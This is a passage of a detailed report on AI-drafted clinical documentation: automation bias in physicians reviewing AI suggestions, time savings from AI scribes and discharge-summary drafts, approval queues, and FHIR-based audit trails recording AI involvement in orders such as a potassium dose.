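Experiments can measure the catch rate more directly, because the researchers know which advice is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram and believed it came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

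| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If the two sets of mammograms were equally hard, radiologists who ignored the suggestions would have done about equally well on both. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms.

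Language models have a similar effect on physicians who know the models' weaknesses. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers randomly divided 44 physicians in Pakistan into two groups between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers left one group's recommendations unaltered and inserted errors into three of the six offered to the other group.

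The first group scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Only half of the second group's cases contained bad advice, so if the good advice helped both groups equally, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. Voluntary use and 20 hours of training were not enough to protect physicians from the errors. However, the trial had no group without AI, so it does not show that physicians would have done better alone.

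Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring, though less direct. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared specialists' notes on patients who had first talked to a chatbot with their notes on other patients. If the specialists had simply adopted the chatbot's assessments, the two sets of notes should have differed. A classifier could barely tell them apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show what the specialists did when the chatbot was wrong.

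Editing records are another clue. At Davis, the scribe's vendor supplied figures for 960 notes, in which physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. Physicians may have read the untouched notes and found nothing to fix, since they found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they formally assessed. Differences between physicians are harder to interpret. One changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%. The first may have had excellent drafts or may have stopped reading them, and the edit count would be low in either case.

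Surveys have the same difficulty. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 41% of 141 British general practitioners who used scribes said they corrected nearly all of the AI's documentation, while 16% said they corrected a tenth or less. In *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era*, Atiku and Olakotan (2026) collected 484 comments from clinicians' forums on Reddit, which give some idea of why clinicians don't always check carefully. One commenter complained that workplaces that reward productivity discourage proofreading. Another described a note that read well but merged a woman's orthopaedic problem with her husband's recent bleed. The physician could reject it only because she or he had been in the room. Anonymous comments can't establish how common such problems are, but the second shows why a quick read for sense is a weak test.

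### A simple model of the errors that get through

The number of errors that reach the record depends on the quality of the drafts and on the quality of the review. If $e$ is the share of drafts with an error and $c$ is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, then

$$\text{errors reaching the record per 1,000 drafts} = 1{,}000 \times e \times (1 - c)$$

The figures in this table are illustrative and do not come from any study.

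| Draft error rate ($e$) | Share caught ($c$) | Drafts with an error, per 1,000 | Errors reaching the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 50 | 20 |
| 4% | 40% | 40 | 24 |
| 1% | 20% | 10 | 8 |
| 1% | 0% | 10 | 10 |

Better drafts may well make reviewers less careful. A physician who signs 20 drafts a day will get about one wrong draft a day if 5% contain errors, but only about one a week if 1% do. After enough clean drafts, checking starts to feel like wasted effort. Dratsch and colleagues built participants' trust the same way, by making the first ten suggestions correct.

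The third row is still better than the first. The reviewer now misses most of the errors, but the drafts contain far fewer of them. If the new system's draft error rate is below the old system's $e(1-c)$, which is 2% in this example, the new system is safer even if nobody reads its drafts. A hospital that worries only about falling vigilance could therefore reject the safer product.

The second row shows when the worry is justified. If the error rate in drafts falls from 5% to 4%, reviewers must still catch half of the errors to keep the total at 20. If they relax and catch only 40%, 24 errors reach the record instead of 20. A small improvement is therefore dangerous when it makes the software seem much more reliable.

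A single catch rate can also hide a large difference between kinds of error. Suppose the 50 errors in the first row are 20 inventions and 30 omissions, and the physician catches 18 of the inventions and 12 of the omissions. The overall catch rate is 60%, but 18 of the 20 missed errors are omissions. A reviewer who is good at removing invented content could look successful while the record steadily loses information.

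The formula counts all errors equally, though some are more harmful than others. If a new version of the software eliminates misspelt names but leaves wrong doses, the count falls while the danger hardly changes, so a hospital should run the calculation separately for serious errors. The formula also leaves out the errors that reviewers can introduce into a correct draft. In practice, hospitals rarely know $c$, because they can count the corrections that physicians make but not the errors that nobody noticed.

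### Errors in notes that people write alone

People make mistakes without AI too, so a fair test compares reviewed drafts with what clinicians would have written themselves. In the largest comparison of products, researchers at the US Veterans Health Administration recorded five simulated primary care visits and gave the recordings to 11 AI scribes and 18 physicians, pharmacists and nurses. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that 30 raters, who did not know who or what had written each note, scored the human notes higher for all five visits. For a patient with chest pain, the scores were 42.2 for people and 34.8 for AI, according to epocrates. The widest gaps were in thoroughness, organisation and usefulness.

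Some of the recordings were difficult for the software. NEJM Clinician notes that two visits included accented speech, one had background noise, and in another the patient and clinician wore masks. The people who wrote the human notes worked from a recording, without a patient in front of them. The raters scored the AI's drafts before any clinician had corrected them, so the study doesn't show how human notes compare with drafts that someone has reviewed and signed.

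The gap between AI and clinicians is narrower in smaller studies. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes from an outpatient clinic, and the AI's notes scored 37.06 out of 40 against 34.6 for the clinicians'. The AI did better on thoroughness and organisation and slightly worse on accuracy. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated patient records, raters noticed 11 inaccuracies in the AI's summaries and 12 in the clinicians'. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study that found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits.

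Human notes look much worse when checked line by line against a transcript. Fox and colleagues did this for 98 clinician-written notes that researchers use as reference answers when grading scribes. Every note differed materially from its transcript, with an average of 10.7 discrepancies per note in the British set and 7.1 in the American one. These results can't be compared directly with the 31.3% figure for scribes, because the two audits used different methods and a good clinician leaves some things out on purpose. Still, a hospital can't assume that its notes were free of errors before it adopted AI. To learn whether AI drafts have helped, it would have to audit signed notes from before and after the change by the same method.

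### Sources, quotations and warning signs

The most common remedy is to cite a source for each statement, as Duke's Scout does. But *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) points out that many citations lead to a whole article or a long section of a guideline, and that readers may take a citation alone as proof. The paper favours exact quotations from the source, which readers can compare with the claim at a glance.

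In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered questions about dermatology cases with help from an AI system that displayed its sources. The researchers concluded that displaying sources can replace scrutiny instead of prompting it, even when the AI's recommendation is wrong and no source could truly support it. The physicians were working on written cases, not treating patients. In drafts, citations also attach only to text that is there, so they can expose an invented splint but not a missing allergy.

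The format of an AI's explanation can also affect whether reviewers catch its errors. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues compared formats in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). According to a summary of their results, *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, radiologists were most accurate when the model set out its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to repeat the model's mistakes when it gave a list of possible diagnoses, a format physicians commonly use.

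Warnings about doubtful advice have better experimental support. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training each assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice contained deliberate errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light with a numerical rating averaged from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9. Because they received both aids together, the trial can't show which one helped. The traffic light also did more than remind physicians to be careful, since it gave them the other models' average rating.

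A warning light is less useful in ordinary practice than when the advice is wrong in half the cases, because most drafts are sound and false alarms start to outnumber real ones. Fox and colleagues improved their AI judges by having them list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. The more sensitive version flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the complete ones. If 50 of every 1,000 notes had an omission, this version would raise about 18 correct flags and 59 false ones. If only 10 did, it would raise about 4 correct flags and 61 false ones, and physicians would soon learn to dismiss the flags.

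### Flags for possible omissions

A list of likely omissions makes the physician's review easier, because they can decide whether each item belongs in the note instead of searching their memory for whatever might be missing. *OmitEHR* (2026) ranks facts from the chart that an AI summary may have left out. Two clinicians reviewed its top ten candidates for each of 25 hospital summaries. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.64 of the ten, and both confirmed 2.84. When an AI judge did the same job as *OmitEHR*, the figures were 3.32 and 0.68. The list is clearly useful, but the gap between 5.64 and 2.84 shows how often qualified people disagree about what a summary needs.

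*CARE* (2026) tested flags while clinicians were reviewing summaries, randomly assigning each document to appear with or without them. The flags covered 56.7% of the true omissions, and clinicians independently highlighted about half of the items that CARE flagged. However, the main measure counted an omission as found if either the clinician or the software had marked it, so a flag would count even if the clinician ignored it. Clinicians marked 33.6 items per document with flags and 33.2 without, so the flags do not seem to have made them search less.

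Reviewers can also show automation bias when they check an AI's flags. In Fox and colleagues' study, a physician and an outside clinician checked samples of the AI's findings, mixed with candidates that the AI had rejected. They judged 45 of the 46 items to be real errors, including all the rejected candidates. Nearly all of the items may have been errors, but Fox and colleagues acknowledge that the result would look the same if clinicians tend to accept the flags they are asked to check.

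### Deciding first, planted errors and reasons for accepting

A physician who chooses a dose before seeing the AI's suggestion can't be swayed by it. The software shows its 40 millimoles only after the physician has entered a number, and prompts a second look if the two differ. In Tan's terms, the physician goes back to making the decision instead of accepting a draft. This suits a single choice such as a dose or a diagnosis, but hardly a two-page note, because a physician who has already written the note doesn't need a draft. It could also lead to errors if physicians defend their first answer against correct advice. In both ChatGPT trials, physicians could open the advice whenever they liked, so neither trial tested the effect of deciding first.

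Hospitals could plant errors in AI drafts to measure how often physicians catch them, which they otherwise don't know. Airports already test screeners this way, using software that adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. A hospital could put a known mistake into one draft in every few hundred and tell the physician right after they sign it. Write isolation makes this safer because the commit check can reject any test draft, no matter who signs it. A mistake in this setup could still hurt someone, so it would be better to start with invented patients in a copy of the EHR. However, physicians may be more alert when they know the patient isn't real.

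Smith and Judeh (2026), in *A prebill control plane for record integrity*, propose a related test for staff who review hospital records before billing. Reviewers would periodically assess matched standard cases with and without AI support, and the hospital would track how many important problems they found, how many false alarms they raised and how long they took. If reviewers' unaided results kept getting worse, the hospital would retrain them or automate less. Smith and Judeh want the results to describe the workflow rather than rank individuals, which should make staff more willing to take part. They have not yet tried the scheme.

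Asking for reasons takes fewer resources, but most people would design it in a way that discourages careful review. If an EHR asks for a reason only when the physician rejects a suggestion, agreeing becomes the quicker choice. Asking in both cases removes that advantage, but physicians would probably type "agree" in a free-text box, and they would learn to pick the top item from a menu. A question with a checkable answer is more promising. Before accepting the potassium order, for example, the physician might have to enter the patient's latest kidney result, which the software can compare with the laboratory's. No trial has yet shown that this catches more errors, but the physician would have to look at the result that makes the dose dangerous.

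## What the extra step costs in time and workload

A physician needs only a few seconds to look up a kidney result before accepting a potassium order, but needs minutes to check an AI-written discharge summary because they have to compare it with days of notes. Whether write isolation saves time overall depends on whether checking the draft takes less time than writing it would have.

### Where the minutes go

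A physician who receives a draft has to open it, read it, check it against the chart, correct it and sign it. If the AI system is separate from the EHR, the physician also has to copy the text across. Most studies can't separate the time spent on each step because they rely on the EHR's logs, which typically record how long a note window stays open. A phone call taken with the window open can therefore count as writing time, while time spent reading a draft in an email program isn't recorded.

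*Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, Rafi and colleagues, 2026) used observers in the consulting rooms of Singapore General Hospital. Nine clinicians each held one clinic with the hospital's own AI scribe and one without, totalling 169 consultations. The scribe had no connection to the EHR, so clinicians transferred its notes by hand. Even including the time spent waiting, reviewing, editing and copying, documentation time fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per consultation. Total time per patient hardly changed (13.7 minutes without the scribe and 13.2 with it), but clinicians spent more of the consultation looking at the patient.

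The nine clinicians were experienced users who chose which clinic to use the scribe in, so others might save less time. The study also didn't test whether the notes were as accurate as before. Accuracy matters in any time study of AI drafts because a clinician who skips the review also finishes sooner.

Checking an AI's output can take more time than the AI saves. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review of 21 studies, covers a German hospital where radiologists began using software that detects possible tumours on prostate scans. Their reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes. The software added findings for them to check and did not take over any of their existing work.

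### Stanford's MedAgentBrief pilot

Discharge summaries should be a better case for AI drafting because they take a long time to write. In Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026), Stanford physician April Liang estimates that each one takes 15 to 30 minutes. She and her colleagues built a tool called MedAgentBrief and tried it for 10 weeks from August 2025 on a 24-bed unit. Every night it read the physicians' signed notes on each patient and drafted an account of the hospital stay. The unit's 11 hospitalists, physicians who specialise in inpatient care, received the drafts by secure email and could ignore them.

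MedAgentBrief produced 1,274 daily summaries covering 384 discharges, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. Physicians edited and used the draft in 219 of those discharges (57%). They gave feedback on 100 drafts and reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and invented content in two.

*MedAgentBrief*, the team's conference abstract, reports how the physicians rated the harm those 100 drafts could have caused if nobody had edited them. They saw no potential for harm in 88. They saw potential for mild harm in 11, which they rated unlikely in nine, likely in one, and extremely likely in one. They rated the remaining draft as likely to cause moderate harm. It reported a switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics but left out that the patient had already finished the treatment course and was taking the tablets to prevent a different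 problem. Independent reviewers later decided that this draft posed no risk.

The time savings were small and not statistically significant. Of the seven physicians with earlier data for comparison, five spent less time per summary, with reductions in the median of up to 2.9 minutes, and two spent up to 1.5 minutes more. TechTarget reports 2.9 minutes as the average saving, but the abstract gives it as the largest, and Stanford likewise says "three minutes at best". Most physicians did not finish their summaries sooner after discharge, and one took 4.3 days longer than before.

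Physicians reported less exhaustion after the pilot. Among the ten who answered surveys both before and after, the average score fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, although two got worse. The pilot had no comparison group, so something else on the unit could have contributed.

### Why the drafts felt faster than they were

More than 65% of the physicians believed that MedAgentBrief saved them time, and nearly a third put the saving at over 15 minutes per summary. The researchers' explanation is that revising a draft feels easier than writing one from scratch. The physician doesn't have to work out a structure, and probably judges how long the job took partly by how hard it was.

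The pilot offers only weak support for this, though it is plausible. The physicians also completed a standard questionnaire on mental workload, and their average score fell from 57.5 to 52.3, a change small enough to be due to chance. Three of the ten reported a higher load than before.

The logs counted time spent in the discharge summary, so they presumably left out both the minutes spent reading the emailed draft and any time physicians saved by not rereading old notes. Liang found the drafts most useful for patients with long stays whom she had met only shortly before discharge. One draft drew her attention to a patient's anaemia, which the patient's regular physician needed to know about. She didn't save much time on such cases, but the summaries were better.

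Scout's trial at Duke found a much larger saving, 37.6%, but participants timed themselves on set tasks and stopped before entering anything in a chart.

### What larger studies of AI scribes found

The largest comparison, published in *JAMA* in April 2026, followed more than 1,800 clinicians who adopted AI scribes and 6,770 who did not, at five US academic medical centres. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* reports that adopters spent 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation and 13 fewer in the EHR overall. A "day" means eight hours of scheduled appointments, according to *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*. Adopters also saw about one extra patient every two weeks, which brought in $167 a month per clinician.

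Clinicians who used the scribe for at least half of their visits saved more time on documentation, about 27 minutes a day according to Healthcare Dive. Only 32% of adopters used it that often. Frequent use may produce larger savings, or clinicians who save more time may use the scribe more.

Randomised trials avoid part of this problem by assigning scribes at random. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, that assigned 238 physicians to one of two products or to neither. Physicians using Nabla cut their time per note by 41 seconds, but the group without a scribe also cut theirs by 18 seconds, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. The difference is 23 seconds per note, or about six minutes over 15 visits. The other product, Microsoft's DAX, made no significant difference.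 Physicians used the scribes in only about 30% of visits, which diluted any effect.

Both use and time savings were much higher in a Wisconsin trial of 66 clinicians, where median use was 71%. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, report that clinicians spent about 20 fewer minutes in notes per eight-hour day. They first found a reduction in after-hours work too, but it was no longer significant once they removed extreme values caused by how they had processed the logs. The *JAMA* study also found no change in after-hours work. At Duke, Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing ambient scribes*, had 160 clinicians try two products in turn. One saved about three minutes a day more than the other, and neither had much effect on evening work.

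A typical clinician with an AI scribe saves between a few minutes and half an hour a day, after counting review time, and still works in the evening. Hospitals may save more by using fewer remote human scribes. The Wisconsin health system cut the number of clinicians using them from 250 to 35 and reduced those costs by $4.4 million.

Managers partly decide how saved time is used. Paul Boyer, a psychotherapist at Kaiser Permanente, told HealthDay (2026) that he spends time correcting an AI scribe that misses emotional tone. He can mostly ignore it for now, but worries that managers will schedule more patients on the assumption that it saves time. Kaiser says it doesn't require clinicians to use AI. Sucharitrak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*, calls the wider pattern a displacement of burden, in which oversight replaces writing and some of the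 work may pass from physicians to nurses and assistants. If a study times only physicians, work passed to a nurse would appear as time saved.

### Reading and writing time for inbox replies

Replies to patients' messages are short, so a draft replaces less writing. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* measured reading and writing time separately. The times in the table are medians, in seconds, so the parts don't add up to the totals.

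| How the reply began | Reading before acting | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank message | 34 | 88 | 157 |
| AI draft, more than 10% kept | 53 | 74 | 153 |
| AI draft, less than 10% kept | 54 | 100 | 171 |

Clinicians who used the draft spent less time writing but more time reading, and the four-second difference in total time was not significant. Measuring only writing time would have shown a 16% saving. Clinicians who discarded most of the draft got no benefit from the time they spent reading it.

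*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* reports that, in research by Tai-Seale and colleagues, physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply, and sent longer messages. According to Physician's Weekly, Garcia and colleagues found no change in reading, writing or reply time among 162 clinicians, who used 20% of the drafts on average. As with MedAgentBrief, the clinicians' rating of their workload fell, from 61.3 to 47.3, even though they saved no time.

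Unused drafts can add to clinicians' workload. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that software at a large New York health system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. According to TechTarget, the researchers estimated that reading both the message and the draft takes 135% longer than reading the message alone, though they couldn't tell how often clinicians read drafts they didn't use. They suggest drafting replies only when a draft is likely to help.

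Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) warns that editing an AI-drafted reply may take longer than writing one. This prediction is based on how much AI drafts differ from clinicians' real replies, and Patient Care Online (2026) notes that the researchers have yet to measure actual editing time. Timothy Burdick, a member of the team, told Today's Hospitalist that a physician who has to change 75% of a message might be better off starting from scratch.

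### When a draft saves time

A short formula shows why drafts help more with some documents than others. If $M$ is the time to write the entry by hand, $r$ the time to review a draft, $p$ the share of drafts that need edits, and $t$ the time those edits take, then

$$\text{saving per entry} = M - (r + p\,t)$$

Suppose a summary takes 10 minutes to write by hand and 3 minutes to review as a draft, and 30% of drafts need 4 minutes of editing. Using drafts saves an average of $10 - (3 + 0.3 \times 4) = 5.8$ minutes per summary. If a message takes 2 minutes to write and 1 to review, and 60% of drafts need 2 minutes of editing, using drafts adds an average of 0.2 minutes per message. These figures and those in the calculations that follow are illustrative.

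The formula assumes that the physician uses every draft. If the physician reads each one but uses only a share $u$ and writes the rest by hand, it becomes

$$\text{saving per entry} = u\,(M - p\,t) - r$$

With the same 10-minute summary, the average saving falls from 5.8 minutes to about 2 if physicians use 57% of drafts, as they did in the MedAgentBrief pilot. If they use only 20%, which is typical of inbox drafts, they lose an average of about 1.2 minutes per summary. The break-even point is 34%. The losses would be smaller in practice because people reject some drafts at a glance, but a hospital that counts only the time saved on accepted drafts will overestimate the benefit.

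Neither version of the formula accounts for errors. If a physician cuts the review from 3 minutes to 1, the time saved rises from 5.8 minutes to 7.8, regardless of how many wrong doses the physician misses.

### The cost of each error caught

The time spent on review can instead be set against the errors it catches. With $e$ again the draft error rate and $c$ the share of errors caught, the cost is

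$$\text{review time per caught error} = \frac{r}{e \times c}$$

| Review time per draft ($r$) | Draft error rate ($e$) | Share caught ($c$) | Review time per caught error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 5% | 60% | 67 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 1% | 20% | 1,000 minutes |
| 4 minutes | 1% | 60% | 667 minutes |

In the first row, a physician spends a little over an hour reviewing drafts for each error removed from the record. In the second, that rises to nearly 17 hours because the drafts are better and the reviewer is less attentive. If the physician's time costs $120 an hour, the cost of catching an error rises from about $130 to about $2,000.

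$2,000 is far too much to spend on preventing a misspelt name or a clumsy sentence. A hospital could check a sample of such entries, or have software check them, and use the physicians' time elsewhere. For potassium in a patient with failing kidneys, $2,000 is a low price for preventing one dangerous dose. But even there, the review in the second row is a poor way to spend the money, because the reviewer misses four errors out of five. The slower, more careful review in the third row can cost less per error caught, if the extra two minutes do raise the catch rate to 60%.

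The sensible policy is therefore to review fewer entries, but thoroughly. If every entry gets the same quick look, reviewers spend most of their time on entries where an error hardly matters, and too little on the few where it could kill someone.

### Drafts inside the record or outside it

An AI tool inside the EHR saves the physician from switching programs and copying text. Tan and colleagues think this manual copying probably reduced the savings they measured in Singapore. Stanford kept running MedAgentBrief and its emails for six months after the pilot, then switched it off in April 2026 ahead of a similar tool from its EHR supplier.

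The same convenience makes a bad draft easier to accept, because a physician has little reason to stop and check a draft that reads well and is already in the right place. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization* (2025) found that drafts from a model inside the EHR needed less editing than physicians' own summaries to approach a quality standard, but contained more invented content.

Keeping the AI tool outside the chart adds a deliberate step, because a physician has to move its text in. But a physician can paste the text without checking it, and the step takes as much effort for a harmless sentence as for a dangerous dose.

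Whether clinicians use a draft may also depend less on where it appears than on how much writing it saves. Physicians used MedAgentBrief's emailed drafts for 57% of discharges, while message drafts in the EHR's inbox are often used about 20% of the time. A discharge summary takes far longer to write than a message, so a draft is worth fetching from another program.

Write isolation doesn't require the tool to be outside the EHR. For most entries, it makes sense to put the draft where the physician works and add extra steps only where they serve a purpose, for example by leaving the potassium dose blank for the physician to fill in.

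### Queues when approvers are scarce

Review takes time, and a draft can also wait before anyone reviews it. When a physician decides to give potassium and enters the order immediately, there is no queue. An AI system can draft orders for a whole ward in seconds, but every order then needs a signature from one of the few people authorized to sign.

Queues grow much faster than the workload does. Suppose one physician does nothing but approve drafts and takes 2 minutes over each on average, which allows 30 an hour. If drafts arrive at random at a rate of $\lambda$ an hour, a standard queueing formula gives the average time from arrival to signature as $1/(30 - \lambda)$ hours:

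| Drafts per hour | Average time to signature |
|---|---|
| 24 | 10 minutes |
| 27 | 20 minutes |
| 29 | 60 minutes |
| 30 or more | The queue keeps growing |

Increasing the number of drafts from 24 to 29, about a fifth, makes the average wait six times as long. A real physician also has patients to see, so the limit is well below 30. An hour's delay hardly matters for a routine discharge summary, but it could be fatal for a patient with a potassium of 2.1 and an irregular heartbeat. The longer an order waits, the more likely a new blood result will make the approval unsafe.

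Requiring a signature doesn't always slow documentation down, however. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* covers 14 emergency departments where clinicians had to review and sign AI-drafted notes. They still finished notes 3.4 hours earlier for patients they admitted and 6 hours earlier for those they sent home. Writing had been the slowest step there, and the AI system sped it up. Where physicians already have a backlog of documents to sign, faster drafting only adds to it.

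A hospital can keep the queue short by limiting what enters it, mostly by not drafting entries nobody asked for. It can sort the rest by urgency instead of arrival time, and page a physician directly about a dangerous result. Physicians will also clear entries more evenly if they share one queue than if each has their own, though a physician who doesn't know the patient needs longer to check the order. Someone also has to cover nights and holidays, when the AI system works at the same speed but fewer people are available to sign.

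The hospital should track the time per review as well as the length of the queue, and treat a sudden drop in review time as a warning that drafts may be getting less careful checks. Reviewing faster is tempting because it shortens the wait so much. If the physician spends 1 minute on each draft instead of 2, capacity doubles and the average wait at 29 drafts an hour drops from 60 minutes to about 2. This would look like a great success on a dashboard that shows only waiting times.

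## What the audit trail must record

A physician may study an AI-drafted potassium order for a minute before signing it, or sign it after a glance. Either way, the chart shows the same name, dose and time. The signature establishes who is responsible for the order, but it may not show how much of the order a machine wrote or how closely anyone read it.

Write isolation makes it easy to trace who authorized a final entry, because a person makes every one. It is harder to trace how AI influenced the entry, especially under the strictest form of isolation, in which the AI tool is read-only. An AI system that saves drafts in the EHR leaves a proposal that an investigator can compare with the signed order. A read-only tool leaves no record there, so text that a physician pastes from it into a note is hard to trace. An investigator could search the tool's stored answers for matching passages if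 the hospital kept them, but the hospital would have no stored answers from a chatbot on the physician's own phone.

Suppose a patient with failing kidneys comes to harm after receiving 40 millimoles of potassium. The AI may have proposed that dose and the physician accepted it, the AI may have proposed 20 and the physician doubled it, or the physician may have written the order without looking at the AI's advice. The signed order looks the same in all three cases, but the hospital has a reason to check every other order the software has proposed only if the error began with the AI.

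### What an investigator needs

FHIR has two kinds of record for this purpose. A `Provenance` record describes how another record came about, including who or what took part and which sources they used. An `AuditEvent` logs something that happened in a system, such as a read, a change or a refused request. The application that makes a change usually prepares the `Provenance`, while the system that handles the request usually logs the `AuditEvent`, so an investigator can compare the two.

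| What to keep | What an investigator can learn from it | Where FHIR can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original draft | Whether the error began with the AI | The stored proposal, linked from `Provenance` as an `entity` |
| Model and prompt versions | Which other entries may have the same fault | A `Device` record for the model and a `DocumentReference` for the prompt |
| Source data given to the AI | Whether the AI had the kidney result | `entity` links to the results |
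| Data the reviewer opened | Whether the physician had the kidney result on screen | `AuditEvent` |
| Edits | What the physician changed | The order's version history |
| Approver | Who accepted the draft, and in what role | `agent` in `Provenance`, with an optional `signature` |
| Times | The sequence of events | `occurred` and `recorded` in `Provenance`, `recorded` in `AuditEvent` |
| Final entry | What took effect | `target` in `Provenance` |

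The links have to point to exact versions. If the laboratory later corrects a potassium result from 2.9 to 3.9, a link that doesn't specify the version will lead to 3.9, a number that neither the AI nor the physician saw.

The audit trail must record which version of the prompt produced each answer. This is easy to neglect because changing a prompt feels less serious than changing a model. When Duke found that Scout sometimes added up doses wrongly, it fixed the problem by changing Scout's instructions. Anyone looking for earlier answers with the same fault would need to know which ones Scout produced under the old instructions.

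### HL7's label for AI-produced data

HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* sets out how to use these records for AI. Software labels a record with the code `AIAST` ("Artificial Intelligence asserted") in a field at the top, where other software can find it whatever the record's type. The code can also mark a single field, such as a diagnosis that an AI added to a report a person wrote. A `Provenance` record can name the model, the prompt, the input data and any person who verified the output. It can also link to a *model card*, a standard description of what a model is for and how its developer built and tested it.

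HL7 acknowledges that the `AIAST` label does not indicate whether a clinician reviewed the output, so an unread note and a checked one carry the same code. The ballot version included experimental codes that might have allowed finer distinctions, but HL7 later removed them. HL7 also defines AI broadly, as any computer logic that might affect how far people can trust the data. If hospitals follow that definition, much of the chart could carry the label, and clinicians may stop noticing it.

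The guide also does not solve the problem of pasted text. HL7 treats each label as a declaration by the system that produced the data, and detecting AI involvement is out of scope. A paragraph that a physician pastes from an outside tool therefore gets no label unless the physician or the EHR adds one. A label can also disappear in transit, because the guide covers only FHIR, not HL7's older formats. Rural and long-term care providers in the US still rely heavily on one of those formats, C-CDA, according to The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*.

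The guide is close to its first release. *Healthcare AI Transparency ballot* (2025) announced in December 2025 that HL7 members would soon vote on it, and the ballot version followed in January. Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026) reported that HL7 was still working through the comments in August 2026 and that the binding content was largely unchanged. By November the working build was numbered 1.0.0 and marked "trial use", although a working build is not an official publication. A hospital should ask a vendor which version its product follows, because the ballot version only recommended the label and the later build always requires it.

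### A sample trail for the potassium order

In this invented example, the AI proposes 40 millimoles of potassium for the patient with a potassium level of 2.9, and the physician lowers the dose because a test showed poor kidney function.

| Time | Event | What the trail keeps | What writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:10:12 | The laboratory reports a potassium of 2.9 | Version 1 of the result | Laboratory system |
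| 08:11:03 | The AI reads the potassium result and the medication list | An `AuditEvent` for each read | EHR server |
| 08:11:09 | The AI proposes 40 millimoles by mouth | The proposal, labelled `AIAST`, with the model version, prompt version and both inputs | The service that runs the AI; the EHR server adds the time |
| 08:29:40 | The physician opens the proposal as a draft order | An `AuditEvent` | EHR server |
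| 08:29:52 | The physician opens the latest kidney test | An `AuditEvent` | EHR server |
| 08:30:20 | The physician changes 40 to 20 | The draft before and after | EHR server |
| 08:30:31 | The physician signs | The physician's identity and role, and the exact version signed | EHR server |
| 08:30:32 | The order takes effect at 20 millimoles | The result of the commit check and the final order | Commit adapter |

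The chart would show only a sensible order for 20 millimoles. The trail shows that the AI proposed 40 without reading a kidney test. Nobody is likely to file an incident report, since no harm was done, but the software may be making the same mistake with other patients. An audit trail that keeps the original drafts lets the hospital learn from errors that physicians catch.

Labelling the signed order is harder. The AI chose the drug and route, and the physician chose the dose, so the hospital could keep the label on the drug and route and remove it from the dose. But the physician picked 20 with the AI's 40 on the screen and might have picked 10 on a blank form, and no field records that kind of influence.

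### What time stamps show about attention

The physician in the example signed 51 seconds after opening the draft, which was long enough to look at the kidney test. The log shows that the test was on the screen but not whether the physician read it, although the halved dose suggests they did.

Timestamps can give stronger evidence that a review was skipped than that it was careful. At 250 words a minute, a 1,500-word discharge summary takes six minutes to read. If a physician opens it and signs four seconds later, they almost certainly didn't read it in those four seconds. Keeping it open for ten minutes is much weaker evidence that they did read it, because they may have been doing something else. Even the four-second signature may be innocent if the physician had already read the draft by email.

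The audit trail can also show events in the wrong order. If the laboratory's clock runs two minutes fast, a result that arrived a minute before the signature will seem to have arrived after it. A hospital should synchronise its clocks and record both when an event happened and when each system logged it.

Patterns across many entries are more informative than the timing of any one entry. Thirty signatures in the same second, for example, indicate a batch approval. But if managers judge individual physicians by their review times, some physicians will leave the window open while they do something else.

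### Why the AI should not write its own log

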